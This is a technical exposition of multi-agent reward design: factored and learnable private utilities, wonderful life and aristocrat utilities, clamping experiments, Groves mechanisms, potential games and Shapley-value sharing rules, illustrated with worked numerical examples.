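P(ε_g | s) is the probability that the agents choose well by their private utilities. It is high when those utilities are learnable, and usually low when each agent in a large group is given the team reward as its private utility. Wolpert associates this factor with machine learning and observes that economists have almost never considered it.

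P(ε_G | ε_g, s) describes alignment, or how well the agents serve G given how well they serve their own utilities. In a factored system, ε_G and ε_g are always equal, so this factor is as good as a designer could reasonably want. It is poor when earnings on the channel are untaxed, because senders on a crowded channel can do as well as possible for themselves and badly for G. This factor is studied in economics and game theory, where designers of auctions and other mechanisms try to align private incentives with a common goal.

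P(G | ε_G, s) describes how high G is, given how well each agent has chosen as measured by G. This depends on how good a local optimum the system has reached. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and G is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If both have chosen B, neither can raise G by switching alone, so each has an intelligence of 1 for G, even though G is 4 below its maximum. Search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum, address this factor. Wolpert and colleagues combined all three approaches by modifying simulated annealing so that learning agents, with private utilities chosen for alignment and learnability, help pick the new solutions it tries.

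The designer can't use the equation to make predictions without knowing or assuming something about each of its three factors. The designer also can't adjust the factors independently, because the design choice s appears in all of them. A new private utility that is easier to learn may therefore also change which local optimum the agents end up in.

### When no reward can be perfect on both counts

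A system is perfectly learnable if every agent's learnability is infinite at every joint action. The denominator of the 1999 ratio must then always be zero, so agent i's private utility g_i must depend only on its own action, which we can write as g_i(z) = ψ_i(z_i).

Wolpert and Tumer show with an example that a perfectly learnable private utility cannot always be factored. Let two agents each choose a real number, and let G = z_1 × z_2. Suppose agent 1 has a factored private utility ψ(z_1), which depends only on its own choice. If z_2 = 1, then G rises whenever z_1 rises, so ψ must be strictly increasing. If z_2 = −1, then G falls whenever z_1 rises, so ψ must be strictly decreasing. No function is both, so no private utility for agent 1 can be both perfectly learnable and factored.

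With ψ(z_1) = z_1, for example, agent 1 earns more by moving from 1 to 3. This move raises G from 2 to 6 when z_2 is 2, but lowers it from −2 to −6 when z_2 is −2. In the second case, the reward gives the agent a very clear signal to move in the wrong direction.

The conflict arises only in some systems. If G ranks agent i's actions in the same order whatever the others do, a private utility that follows that ranking meets both conditions perfectly. For instance, when G is a sum of separate contributions, as in the example with 100 agents, each agent can receive its own contribution as its reward. If the order ever changes with the others' actions, no utility that depends on z_i alone can be factored. On the channel, sending is better than silence when four others are sending and worse when five are, so no reward for the agents can meet both conditions perfectly.

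Wolpert's 2003 chapter uses an example with two actions and two situations to show that a factored utility's learnability can have a finite upper limit. Suppose action a is better for G in one situation and action b in the other, and the agent meets both equally often without knowing which it is in. In any factored utility, the reward for a must exceed the reward for b by some C > 0 in the first situation and fall short of it by some D > 0 in the second. The expected rewards of the two actions then differ by |C − D|/2. Rewards must also vary between the situations, and if both actions have equal weight, the spread in the 2003 formula is at least (C + D)/4. Learnability is therefore at most 2|C − D|/(C + D), which is always less than 2. If C and D are equal, learnability is zero, and the agent cannot learn a preference for either action from its average rewards.

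Factoredness and learnability also tend to conflict in practice. Tumer and Wolpert explain that a utility has to be complex to account for whether an agent is working against the others, which makes it harder to optimise.

Wolpert and Tumer conclude that designers must usually settle for a high degree of both factoredness and learnability. They advise increasingly emphasizing factoredness as the system approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that it does not converge to the wrong point. This implies that learnability matters relatively more early on.

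A simple case shows why this could work. Suppose two agents choose numbers z_1 and z_2, both starting at zero, and G = −(z_1 + z_2 − 10)², which is highest when the numbers add up to 10. If each agent's reward is its own number, both will quickly learn to choose larger numbers, and every increase raises G until the total reaches 10. After that, the same reward leads them past the target. A designer who switched to a factored reward near 10 would get both the fast start and the right end point. But the advice doesn't include a rule for when to switch, and a designer often doesn't know how close the system is to an equilibrium.

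The other way to settle the conflict is to require factoredness and look for the most learnable utility that has it. Wolpert and Tumer set this up as a search among the factored utilities for the one with the lowest expected inverse of learnability. They arrived at a version of the wonderful life utility, which subtracts from G the value G would have if the agent's action were replaced by a fixed one. The same search with opacity as the measure produced the aristocrat utility, which instead subtracts an average of G over the agent's actions.

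## Which rewards meet both conditions?

The wonderful life utility and the aristocrat utility both subtract from G something that the agent cannot influence. Any private utility of this form is a difference utility:

g_i(z) = G(z) − D(z_-i),

where D can be any function of the other agents' actions. The proof that difference utilities are factored takes two lines. If z and z′ differ only in agent i's action, then z_-i = z′_-i and D has the same value at both. Therefore

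g_i(z) − g_i(z′) = G(z) − G(z′),

and the two changes always have the same sign. They are also the same size, which is more than factoredness requires and makes the system an exact potential game.

### What the subtracted term changes

Suppose the other agents' actions vary from round to round but do not depend on what agent i does in the current round. Subtracting D then lowers the expected reward of every action by the same amount, so the difference in expected reward between any two actions is the same as under the team reward.

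D does affect the spread of the agent's reward. While the agent repeats action a, the variance of its reward is Var[G(a, z_-i) − D(z_-i)], which is small if D rises and falls with G as the others change their actions. The 2003 version of learnability divides the gap by the spread, so a designer who has decided on a difference utility can choose D purely to reduce the spread.

One D has to serve for all of the agent's actions, although G may respond to the others differently for each of them. Let f(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, and let M(z_-i) = Σ f(a) G(a, z_-i) be the average of G over the agent's actions, with the others' actions fixed. For each action, the reward splits into two parts:

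G(a, z_-i) − D(z_-i) = [G(a, z_-i) − M(z_-i)] + [M(z_-i) − D(z_-i)].

For any z_-i, the first bracket averages to zero over the agent's actions. The covariances between the brackets therefore cancel in the average over actions, which leaves

Σ f(a) Var[G(a, z_-i) − D(z_-i)] = Σ f(a) Var[G(a, z_-i) − M(z_-i)] + Var[M(z_-i) − D(z_-i)].

D appears only in the last term, which is zero when D equals M plus any constant. The most learnable difference utility is therefore the aristocrat utility,

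AU_i(z) = G(z) − Σ f(a) G(a, z_-i).

Wolpert and Tumer chose the name because the reward measures how far the agent's actual action is above or below its average one. The derivation assumes that the others' actions have the same distribution whatever agent i does. In Tumer and Wolpert's setting, where the variances come from each agent's training data, the result holds only under what they call "benign approximations". Some later deep-learning methods used the same average, called a "counterfactual baseline".

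### An average that changes when the agent uses it

Suppose an agent on the channel sends half of the time. With four others sending, G is 25 if the agent sends and 24 if it stays silent, so the average is 24.5. The agent's AU reward is then +0.5 for sending and −0.5 for silence. With five others sending, G is 24 if the agent sends and 25 if it stays silent, so its AU reward is −0.5 for sending and +0.5 for silence.

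The probabilities f(a) describe how the agent behaved before it received AU as its reward, and learning from AU changes that behaviour. If the agent comes to send 90% of the time, the average of G with four others sending becomes 24.9, and AU for the new probabilities would be 0.1 for sending and −0.9 for silence. The agent's current reward, which was computed from the old probabilities, is then no longer its AU. The designer can recompute it, but the new reward may change the agent's behaviour again. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem. They say there are ways around it, but in practice they often find it easier to use a utility that does not depend on the agent's own probabilities.

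An AU computed with out-of-date probabilities loses some learnability but is still factored, because the average it subtracts still depends only on the others' actions.

### Replacing the agent's action with a fixed one

The wonderful life utility avoids the problem by replacing the average over actions with one fixed action, the clamping parameter CL_i:

WLU_i(z) = G(z) − G(CL_i, z_-i).

WLU takes its name from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. The second term depends only on the other agents' actions, so WLU is a difference utility and is factored for every choice of CL_i.

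If the clamp on the channel is silence and four others are sending, an agent receives 25 − 24 = 1 for sending and 24 − 24 = 0 for silence. When five others are sending, it receives −1 for sending and 0 for silence. These are the same rewards it receives under the toll from the earlier example, which charged each sender 1 for every other sender. If the clamp is sending and four others are sending, the agent receives 0 for sending and −1 for silence. Both rewards are 1 lower than with the silence clamp, so the agent still gains 1 by sending.

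To see how much noise each reward removes, suppose the agent and the 11 others each send independently with probability ½. The agent then lowers G by 2 on average when it sends, so it should learn to stay silent. The table gives each reward's variance, averaged over the agent's two actions, and the number of trials of each action needed for the gap of 2 to equal two standard errors.

| Reward | Sending / silence, 4 others sending | Sending / silence, 5 others sending | Variance | Trials of each action |
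|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 25 / 24 | 24 / 25 | 27.5 | 55 |
| WLU, clamp to silence | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| AU at even odds | 0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5 / 0.5 | 2.75 | 6 |

Subtracting any sensible term gives most of the improvement over the team reward. Using AU instead of WLU halves the remaining variance.

The clamp does not have to be an action the agent could take, because the designer uses it only in a calculation. On the channel, the designer could clamp the agent to half a sender. With four others sending, the formula x(10 − x) gives 4.5 × 5.5 = 24.75, so the agent receives 0.25 for sending and −0.75 for silence. Both rewards are 0.25 below AU at even odds. This gap is the same however many others send, so this WLU is just as learnable as AU.

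The match is exact here because G is quadratic. In general, clamping to the average action replaces the average of G over the agent's actions with G at the average action. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. The two are equal if G is linear in the agent's action, and Wolpert and Tumer expect them to be close if G is fairly smooth.

### Scaling the reward differently in different situations

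Wolpert's broader definition of difference utilities lets the designer multiply G − D by a positive factor that may also depend on the others' actions. The result is still factored, since a positive factor cannot reverse the sign of a change.

His "collapsed utility" uses this freedom. It applies when, for any given actions of the others, G can take at most two values as the agent varies its own action. The agent receives 1 if its action gives the higher value, and 0 if it gives the lower value or the two values are equal. On the channel, it gives 1 for sending and 0 for silence when four others send, and the reverse when five others send. Wolpert predicted that in suitable conditions, agents with this reward and a low enough temperature would achieve a higher G than agents with the team reward could at any temperature.

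One of those conditions is that, for any two actions, the agent's data leave little doubt about the reward for at least one of them. This is likely when the other agents have settled into fixed behaviour. When the condition fails, the collapsed utility can mislead the agent, because it discards the size of an action's effect on G. If four other agents send 60% of the time and eight send the rest of the time, an agent that also sends lowers G by 2.2 on average, but the collapsed utility averages 0.6 for sending and 0.4 for silence.

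### Which clamp works best?

In their first experiments with WLU, Wolpert and Tumer clamped each agent's action to zero. In 2001 they looked for the clamp that makes the reward most learnable by minimising the expected value of 1/λ², where λ is the gradient form of learnability. After several approximations, they concluded that the best clamp is each agent's own average action, weighted toward recent actions.

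Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, tested this on the bar problem. Each of 60 agents chose one of seven nights to attend a bar every week for 500 weeks. A night with y visitors contributed y·exp(−y/c) to the global reward, with c = 3, so a night contributed the most when it had three visitors.

With so many agents and such a small bar, an even spread is a poor solution, giving a global reward of about 3.4 a week. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. A selfish agent would not want to be one of the 42. But with WLU and a clamp of staying at home, an agent's reward is its night's contribution to G minus what that contribution would have been with one visitor fewer. For the 42 agents, this is close to 0, because one more visitor hardly matters on a night that is already overcrowded.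 If one of them moved to a night with three visitors, its reward would fall to about −0.05, so it has no reason to move.

The agents were simple learners. Each kept an estimate of its reward for every night, with more weight on recent weeks, and chose nights with the exponential rule described earlier, at a constant temperature. They began with a period of random choices. Wolpert and Tumer compared the team reward with three versions of WLU:

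- Clamping to zero, as if the agent had stayed at home.
- Clamping to ones, as if it had gone to the bar on all seven nights.
- Clamping to the average, as if one-seventh of it had gone on each night.

On average over 100 runs, agents with the average clamp quickly reached the best global reward, and those with the zero clamp quickly reached a fairly good one. The ones clamp and the team reward both did very poorly, although both are factored. The ones clamp's failure shows that subtracting a counterfactual value of G does not by itself make a reward easy to learn. An agent that attended one night differs from its clamped version on the six other nights, so random variation in attendance on all six affects its reward.

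Wolpert and Tumer then had the agents attend several nights a week. They kept the number of possible actions at seven so that the learning problem stayed about the same size. With three nights, for example, an agent could choose nights 1 to 3, nights 2 to 4, and so on round the week. They raised c from 3 to 15 as the number of nights rose from one to six, to keep the bar about equally crowded.

The average clamp did well in every version, while the zero clamp did slightly worse as agents attended more nights. The ones clamp improved steadily, almost matching the zero clamp at three nights and matching the average clamp at six. At six nights, the average action gives each night a weight of 6/7, which is close to attending all seven. This is what the theory predicts if the best clamp is the one nearest to the agent's usual behaviour. The team reward did much worse with more nights.

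In a companion paper, Wolpert and Tumer report that the three versions of WLU worked best at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.02, while the team reward worked best between 0.1 and 0.2. They compared the rewards at these settings, so an unsuitable temperature does not explain the team reward's poor results.

Wolpert and Tumer gave every agent the same fixed clamp instead of the one their calculation recommended, assuming that agents choose all actions equally often. That was true in the initial random period but became less accurate as the agents settled on particular nights. The average clamp still did well, so a rough guess at an agent's usual behaviour was good enough in these simulations.

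Wolpert and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of 100 people who each chose three of four formats for their music. The global utility depended on people's tastes, their neighbours' choices, and prices, which fell as a format became more popular. Clamping an agent to "all four formats" worked far better than clamping it to "no format". An agent's actual choice of three formats is closer to all four than to none.

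AU can have a large advantage over WLU. In the simulations with inaccurate measuring devices, Tumer and Wolpert increased the number of devices, and so the number of agents, from 100 to 1,000. More devices offer more ways to cancel out errors, but they also make each agent's reward noisier. Only the agents with AU benefited more from the extra devices than random selection did. With 1,000 devices, the AU agents' error was up to 20 times smaller than a simple search's.

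### Effect sets

Clamping only the agent's own action may not be enough if other agents react to it later. In the earlier example, two agents start with moves a and b, and agent 2's next state is y = a + b. Let G = 2a − 3y, which equals −a − 3b, so agent 1 should choose a low number. If the designer clamps a to zero but leaves y as observed, the subtracted term is −3y and agent 1's private utility is G − (−3y) = 2a. This leads agent 1 to choose a high number, which lowers G.

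Wolpert and Tumer therefore define an agent's effect set as every part of the history, now and later, that would change if the agent's action changed. In this example, the effect set contains both a and y. They proved that the private utilities are factored if the designer clamps each agent's whole effect set. The agent's action cannot change anything left unclamped, so it cannot change the subtracted term. Clamping a larger set that contains the effect set also works, but a designer who leaves out part of the effect set loses the guarantee.

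The clamped history does not have to be one that could occur. The designer takes the real history, overwrites the effect set with fixed values, and evaluates G. This requires knowing what the agent affects, but not how the system would have developed if the agent had acted differently.

The convenience can reduce learnability. If the designer clamps both a and y to zero in the example, the subtracted term is zero and agent 1 receives the team reward, −a − 3b, with all the noise from b. If the designer instead reruns the system with a = 0, then y becomes b, the subtracted term is −3b, and the private utility is −a, which is factored and free of noise. But Wolpert and Lawson point out that rerunning a large system separately for every agent can take too much computation, so they looked for ways to correct the observed history instead.

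Wolpert and Tumer also proved a theorem on when WLU is more learnable than G. For joint actions, it compares the gradient forms of learnability:

λ_i,WLU(z) / λ_i,G(z) = ‖∂G(z)/∂z_-i‖ / ‖∂G(z)/∂z_-i − ∂G(CL_i, z_-i)/∂z_-i‖.

The proof relies on the subtracted term having zero slope with respect to agent i's action. Both utilities therefore have the same numerator in λ and differ only in their slopes with respect to the others' actions. The ratio is large if the others affect G in almost the same way whether or not the designer clamps agent i. Wolpert and Tumer expect this when the clamped set is a small part of the system. For systems that run over time, the theorem requires the clamped set to contain the agent's effect set.

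WLU is not always more learnable than G. Suppose an agent on the channel is sending, the clamp is silence, and sending can vary continuously. With eight others sending, G has a slope of −8 with respect to each of the others' actions, and the subtracted term has a slope of −6. The difference is −2, so WLU is four times as learnable as G. With five others sending, the slopes are −2 and 0. The difference is again −2, so WLU is only as learnable as G. G is nearly flat there because it is close to its peak, so it contains little noise for WLU to remove.

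The clamp value also affects the ratio. If G = z_1 × z_2, agent 1's WLU is (z_1 − CL_1) × z_2, where CL_1 is the clamp value. Clamping to 0 gives G itself, so it removes none of the noise from agent 2. If agent 1 usually chooses numbers near 5, clamping to 5 removes most of that noise because z_1 − CL_1 is usually close to zero.

### How economists use the same subtraction

Economists had already used payments of this form. In mechanisms named after Theodore Groves, people report how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and the organiser chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each person then receives a payment equal to the total value reported by the others, minus a term that does not depend on that person's report. The outcome's worth to the person plus this payment is a difference utility, with G as the total value.

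For example, say three bidders in an auction value a single object at 10, 7 and 4. In a common version of the mechanism, the term subtracted for each bidder is the total value the others could have had without that bidder. The highest bidder gets the object and pays 7, for a net gain of 3. This equals its WLU with a clamp of "absent", since the total value is 10 with that bidder and 7 without. The other two gain nothing, because the total would still be 10 if either were absent.

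These payments are meant to make people reveal what they privately know. A bidder in this auction cannot gain by misreporting, because its net gain rises and falls with the true total value. A designer of artificial agents doesn't have this problem, because the agents have no hidden preferences. Tumer and Wolpert add that conventional mechanism design assumes human participants and does not handle arbitrary private and world utilities. In a Groves mechanism, G is the outcome's total value to the participants, but a difference utility can start from any G, such as the scientific value of the data that a group of rovers collects.

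Wolpert and Tumer compare the zero clamp to the economic technique of "endogenizing externalities", which makes an agent bear the costs it imposes on others. The zero clamp did worse than the average clamp in the bar problem, which they take as evidence that economists overlook the noise in an agent's reward. Wolpert and colleagues describe the "no format" clamp as essentially a Groves mechanism and draw a similar conclusion. These results do not show that Groves mechanisms fail at their own task, because a bidder who already knows what the object is worth and understands the rules does not have to find the best bid by trial and error, so noise matters much less.

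### What the designer has to know and pay

To give agents the team reward, the designer only has to measure G. A difference utility such as WLU or AU also requires the value of G at a joint action that did not occur, so the designer needs a formula or a good model for G. For example, a meter that measures total traffic cannot show what the traffic would have been without one router. Clamping to an average action requires even more, because G must have a value for fictional actions such as half a sender. A formula like x(10 − x) easily provides one, but a physical test cannot include half a router.

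When the formula is known, calculating WLU can take less information than calculating G. A sender on the channel can calculate its WLU, 9 − 2x, from the number of other senders alone. In the bar problem with one night a week, the zero clamp requires only the attendance on the agent's own night. The ones clamp requires the attendance on the six other nights, and the average clamp and the team reward require all seven. The average clamp was the most learnable reward in those experiments, but it requires as much attendance data as the team reward, so a designer with limited bandwidth might reasonably prefer the zero clamp.

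Like the utilities with the toll, difference utilities generally do not add up to G. For example, when nobody sends on the channel, G is 0 but the agents' AUs at even odds total −54. This is harmless when the rewards are training signals. If they were money paid to people or companies, somebody would have to cover any shortfall or keep any surplus, as organisers of Groves mechanisms must.

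## How do these conditions relate to potential games?

Game theorists had been studying the structure behind factoredness for a different purpose since Robert Rosenthal's *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973). The paper considers agents that share resources, such as roads or network links. Each agent chooses a set of resources, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many agents use it. These games are now called congestion games.

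Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium, which is one where no agent randomises. Many other games, such as matching pennies, have none. In that game, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always do better by switching.

The proof relies on one function. If n_r agents use resource r, and d_r(k) is the delay on r when it has k users, let

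P(z) = Σ_r [d_r(1) + d_r(2) + … + d_r(n_r)].

Suppose an agent leaves a road with five users for a road with two. P loses the term d(5) for the old road and gains d(3) for the new one. The agent's own delay also changes from d(5) to d(3), so it changes by the same amount as P. This is true whichever agent moves. A joint action with the lowest possible P is therefore an equilibrium, because any agent that could shorten its own delay by switching roads would also lower P.

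In *Potential Games*, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996) called any function that tracks every agent's incentives in this way a "potential". They also proved a converse, that every game in which the changes match exactly has the same structure as some congestion game. The resources in that game may be artificial, and some may get better with more users.

### Four kinds of potential

Let Δg_i and ΔP be the changes in agent i's private utility and in P when agent i alone changes its action. Game theorists distinguish several kinds of potential by how closely the two changes must agree. The table's last column shows which private utilities make the global utility G a potential of each kind.

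| Kind of potential | Condition | Private utilities for which P = G |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Δg_i = ΔP | Difference utilities |
| Weighted | Δg_i = w_i ΔP, with w_i > 0 | Difference utilities times a positive constant for each agent |
| Ordinal | Δg_i and ΔP have the same sign | Factored utilities |
| Generalised ordinal | If Δg_i > 0, then ΔP > 0 | Utilities that rise only when G rises |

Each kind of potential game includes the kinds above it. The ordinal row needs no proof because its condition with P = G is the definition of factoredness.

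For the exact row, the previous section showed that a difference utility always changes by as much as G. Conversely, if G is an exact potential, then g_i − G stays the same whenever agent i alone changes its action, so it can depend only on what the others do. Writing this difference as −D_i(z_-i) gives g_i = G − D_i(z_-i), which is a difference utility.

Wolpert and Tumer use the term more narrowly in their 1999 report. They say a team game, in which every agent receives G, is "also known as an 'exact potential game'", citing Monderer and Shapley. Every team game is an exact potential game, but so are all collectives with WLU or AU and many games whose potential is unrelated to G.

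Factored utilities do not always have an exact potential. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and G = z_1 × z_2. Agent 1 receives G and agent 2 receives 2G. These utilities are factored, and G is a weighted potential with weights 1 and 2. To test for an exact potential, Monderer and Shapley have two agents take turns changing their actions until both return to their starting actions, then add up each mover's gains. If the game has an exact potential, the gains sum to zero because the potential returns to its starting value. In this game, suppose both agents start at 0. Agent 1 moves to 1 and gains nothing, then agent 2 moves to 1 and gains 2. Agent 1 returns to 0 and loses 1, then agent 2 returns to 0 with no change in utility. The gains sum to 1, so this game has no exact potential.

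A two-player game has an exact potential if and only if every loop of this kind adds up to zero. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) shows that agents who each know only their own utilities can check this by exchanging relatively little information, but that checking for an ordinal potential is hard. A designer who writes all the utilities can build in the potential from the start. The difficulty matters when the utilities belong to people or companies and somebody wants to know whether their incentives already give the game a potential.

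The generalised ordinal condition is the one-way version of factoredness, in which G must rise whenever an agent's private utility rises. As noted earlier, even a constant reward satisfies it. In their routing paper, Wolpert and Tumer describe factoredness even more loosely, writing that a change that raises an agent's private utility cannot decrease G. Taken alone, that sentence would allow G to stay the same, so matching pennies would qualify with any constant G, even though its players can keep switching forever. A potential must rise strictly with each improvement to rule out such cycles.

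### Why the improvements must come to an end

Suppose a game has finitely many joint actions and a potential P of any of these four kinds. The agents change their actions one at a time, each only when the change raises its private utility. Every change strictly raises P, so no joint action can repeat. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the sequence must end, and it can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its action alone.

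At each step, an agent only has to find an action that improves its own reward. It doesn't have to know P or find its best action, and the agents can take turns in any order. In a factored system, where P can be G itself, each of these improvements also raises G.

Conversely, if every sequence of improvements in a finite game must end, the game has a generalised ordinal potential. To construct one, give each joint action the negative of the length of the longest sequence of improvements starting from it. Each improvement shortens the longest remaining sequence, so this function rises at every step.

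The proof gives only a loose limit on how long the agents will take. The bar problem with 60 agents and seven nights has about 5 × 10^50 joint actions, and the proof shows only that the agents never visit the same one twice. It also assumes that the agents move one at a time, whereas the eight agents in the earlier example all joined the channel in the same round.

### When the potential is not G

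The channel with selfish agents, where each of x senders earns 10 − x, is a congestion game. In terms of earnings instead of delays, Rosenthal's potential is

P(x) = 9 + 8 + … + (10 − x) = 10x − x(x + 1)/2.

| Senders (x) | G | P |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | 24 | 39 |
| 7 | 21 | 42 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 11 | −11 | 44 |
| 12 | −24 | 42 |

G is highest with five senders, but P is highest with nine or ten. If nobody is sending at first, nine agents start sending one after another, with gains of 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. If all twelve are sending, two of them stop, with gains of 2 and 1. In both cases the agents reach a maximum of P, as the finite-improvement proof guarantees. As the number of senders rises from five to nine, P rises by 10 and G falls by 16.

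P is the sum of what each sender earned when it joined. It leaves out the loss of 1 that each new sender caused every agent already there. These losses total x(x − 1)/2, which is the difference between P and G.

A sender's earnings equal P(x) − P(x − 1). This is the sender's WLU with silence as the clamp, but computed from P instead of G. The selfish agents therefore have exactly the rewards a designer would give them to maximise P.

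The existence of a potential is weak evidence that a collective will do well. Suppose each agent can send or stay silent, and every agent gains the same amount h(k) by sending when k others are sending. Then, for any h, the sum h(0) + h(1) + … + h(x − 1) is an exact potential, where x is the number of agents sending. With the earlier reward of 1 for sending and 0 for silence, the potential is x, which is highest where G is lowest.

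Selfish routing is the same case. Suppose twelve drivers can take a wide road, which always takes 10 minutes, or a narrow one, which takes x minutes when x drivers use it. Each driver on the narrow road saves 10 − x minutes, so the total time saved is x(10 − x), just like G on the channel. Total driving time is lowest, at 95 minutes, when five drivers take the narrow road. Selfish drivers settle with nine or ten on the narrow road, for a total of 111 or 120 minutes. The total with ten is the same as if the narrow road did not exist.

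Wolpert and Tumer write that a factored system cannot have a tragedy of the commons, in the sense that optimal global behaviour corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. This holds because the system's potential is the collective objective G. The selfish channel is also a potential game, but its potential is not G, and it does have a tragedy of the commons.

If the agents' existing utilities have an exact potential P, and a designer adds payments with an exact potential Q, the combined utilities have the exact potential P + Q. The toll from the earlier example has the potential −x(x − 1)/2, or minus the number of pairs of senders, and adding this to P gives G. A regulator who can't change people's goals can therefore look for payments whose potential is G − P. This requires knowing both functions, and it works this neatly only if people's existing utilities have an exact potential.

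### Making G the potential

Engineers took up this approach for groups of autonomous machines. Arslan, Marden and Shamma study vehicles that must divide themselves among a set of targets, and treat each vehicle as a self-interested player. The designer must give the vehicles local utilities that are aligned with the global utility, and a negotiation mechanism for settling on an assignment. Making G the potential aligns the utilities, and any procedure that reaches equilibria in potential games is then a candidate for the negotiation mechanism.

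A small example shows how a utility can be both local and aligned. Suppose two vehicles choose between two targets worth 10 each. The strong vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8 and the weak one with probability 0.2, independently of each other. G is the expected value of the targets on which at least one vehicle succeeds. If the vehicles go to different targets, G = 8 + 2 = 10. If they go to the same one, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so G = 8.4.

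With WLU and a clamp of "absent", the strong vehicle receives 8.4 − 2 = 6.4 when both vehicles are at the same target and 8 when they are apart. The weak one receives 8.4 − 8 = 0.4 together and 2 apart. If they are together, either vehicle would gain 1.6 by moving to the other target, and G would rise by the same amount. To calculate its reward, a vehicle needs only the value of its own target and the success probabilities of the vehicles there.

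The vehicles keep switching targets endlessly if each target's value is divided equally among those that go there, although this division may look more natural. At the same target, they receive 4.2 each. The strong vehicle leaves because it can earn 8 alone, and the weak vehicle follows because it earns only 2 alone. Each move benefits the vehicle that makes it, and after four moves both are back where they started. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium and no potential of any of the four kinds.

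### Which sharing rules always have an equilibrium?

In some systems, the organiser has to hand out exactly what the group produces, or collect exactly what it costs. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to do this. Each agent receives the amount it would add if the agents arrived one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. When the two vehicles share a target, the weak one adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it receives 1.2. The strong one adds 8 or 6.4, so it receives 7.2. These payments add up to 8.4. Each vehicle now earns 0.8 more by going to a separate target, so the chase ends.

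Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, describe the Shapley value as a promising way to assign utilities in distributed control and write that it often produces games with pure equilibria of near-optimal efficiency. The channel is an exception. All senders there are alike, so the Shapley value gives each one an equal share of G, and that share is 10 − x. The selfish agents already receive their Shapley values, yet G still ends up at 9 or 0.

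Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, asked which sharing rules guarantee a pure equilibrium. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The total welfare is a sum over resources, and the welfare at each resource depends only on which agents use it.
- An agent's utility is the sum of its shares at the resources it uses, and each share depends only on who else is there.
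- Resources with the same welfare function have the same sharing rule.
- The rule must guarantee a pure equilibrium for every possible set of resources and every set of actions the agents might have.

Under these assumptions, the rule must be a generalised weighted Shapley value of some welfare function. The weights allow some agents to receive larger shares than others, and "generalised" means the rule may also rank agents in priority classes. All such rules produce potential games, of a kind slightly broader than weighted potential games.

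Under the theorem, the rule's payments are the Shapley values of the total it distributes, whether or not that total equals the welfare produced. Earlier results covered only rules that distribute exactly the welfare produced, and they relied on one especially difficult welfare function. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved the theorem for any welfare functions the designer may have. They call the result perhaps surprising, since potential games are a fairly small subset of the games with pure equilibria.

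The proof shows that if a rule breaks any of several conditions, there is a game in which it leaves the agents without an equilibrium. One condition concerns what each group of agents adds to the welfare beyond what its smaller subgroups add. In the vehicle example, the weak vehicle contributes 2, the strong one 8, and the pair 8.4 − 2 − 8 = −1.6. A rule that guarantees equilibria must divide each group's contribution among its members so that nobody's share has the opposite sign. The Shapley value gives each vehicle half of the −1.6. Equal division breaks the condition because it gives the weak vehicle 2.2 more than it would get alone and the strong one 3.8 less. The weak vehicle gains by joining the strong one even though the two are worth less together than separately, which is why it keeps chasing the other.

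The theorem doesn't guarantee that G is the potential. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also show that every rule with guaranteed equilibria gives agents their marginal contributions, possibly weighted, to some function. In the simplest case, with equal weights and no priority classes, that function is the potential. For the selfish channel agents, it is P. A designer who wants it to be G can reward each agent with its marginal contribution to G, which is WLU with a clamp of "absent". This is also easier to compute, because a marginal contribution requires only two values of the welfare function, whereas the Shapley value for one of twelve agents is in general an average over 2,048 possible groups of earlier arrivals.

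The drawback is that marginal contributions usually don't add up to the total. On the channel, no sharing rule can both divide exactly G among the senders and be factored. With six agents sending, G is 24, and it would rise to 25 if any one of them stopped. A factored rule must therefore give each sender less than the 0 it would get by stopping, but six negative rewards cannot add up to 24. An organiser who has to distribute exactly G must accept a potential other than G or include the silent agents in the sharing.

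The fourth assumption is the most demanding. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues stress that other rules may work if the agents' possible actions are restricted, for example when each agent can choose only one resource at a time. A designer who knows which system the agents will work in needs an equilibrium only in that system. The theorem is most relevant to a designer who writes one sharing rule and uses it in every system where the agents are placed.

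### No counterpart of learnability

Knowing that a game has a potential doesn't show a designer how clearly agents can see the effects of their own actions. Adding any function of the others' actions to an agent's utility doesn't change the differences in the definitions, so the potential stays the same. On the channel, the team reward, WLU and AU all have G as an exact potential, and they give the agents the same improvements and equilibria. But in the earlier comparison, an agent needed about nine times as many trials to learn from the team reward as from AU.

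The finite-improvement proof assumes that each change raises the utility of the agent that makes it, with the others' actions held fixed. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the effect of a change from noisy rewards, and it can easily pick the worse action. Whenever it switches to the worse action, it lowers the potential, and the proof no longer guarantees that the sequence of changes will end.

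Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that several well-understood learning rules still converge to an equilibrium in potential games. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and a large group with the team reward may take a very long time to reach one, as it did in the bar simulations.

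## How good are the outcomes at which no agent can improve?

Factored systems can have poor equilibria. For example, two agents each choose A or B, and each receives G as its reward. G is 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to B alone would receive 0 instead of 1, but it is a poor one because G would be 2 if both chose B.

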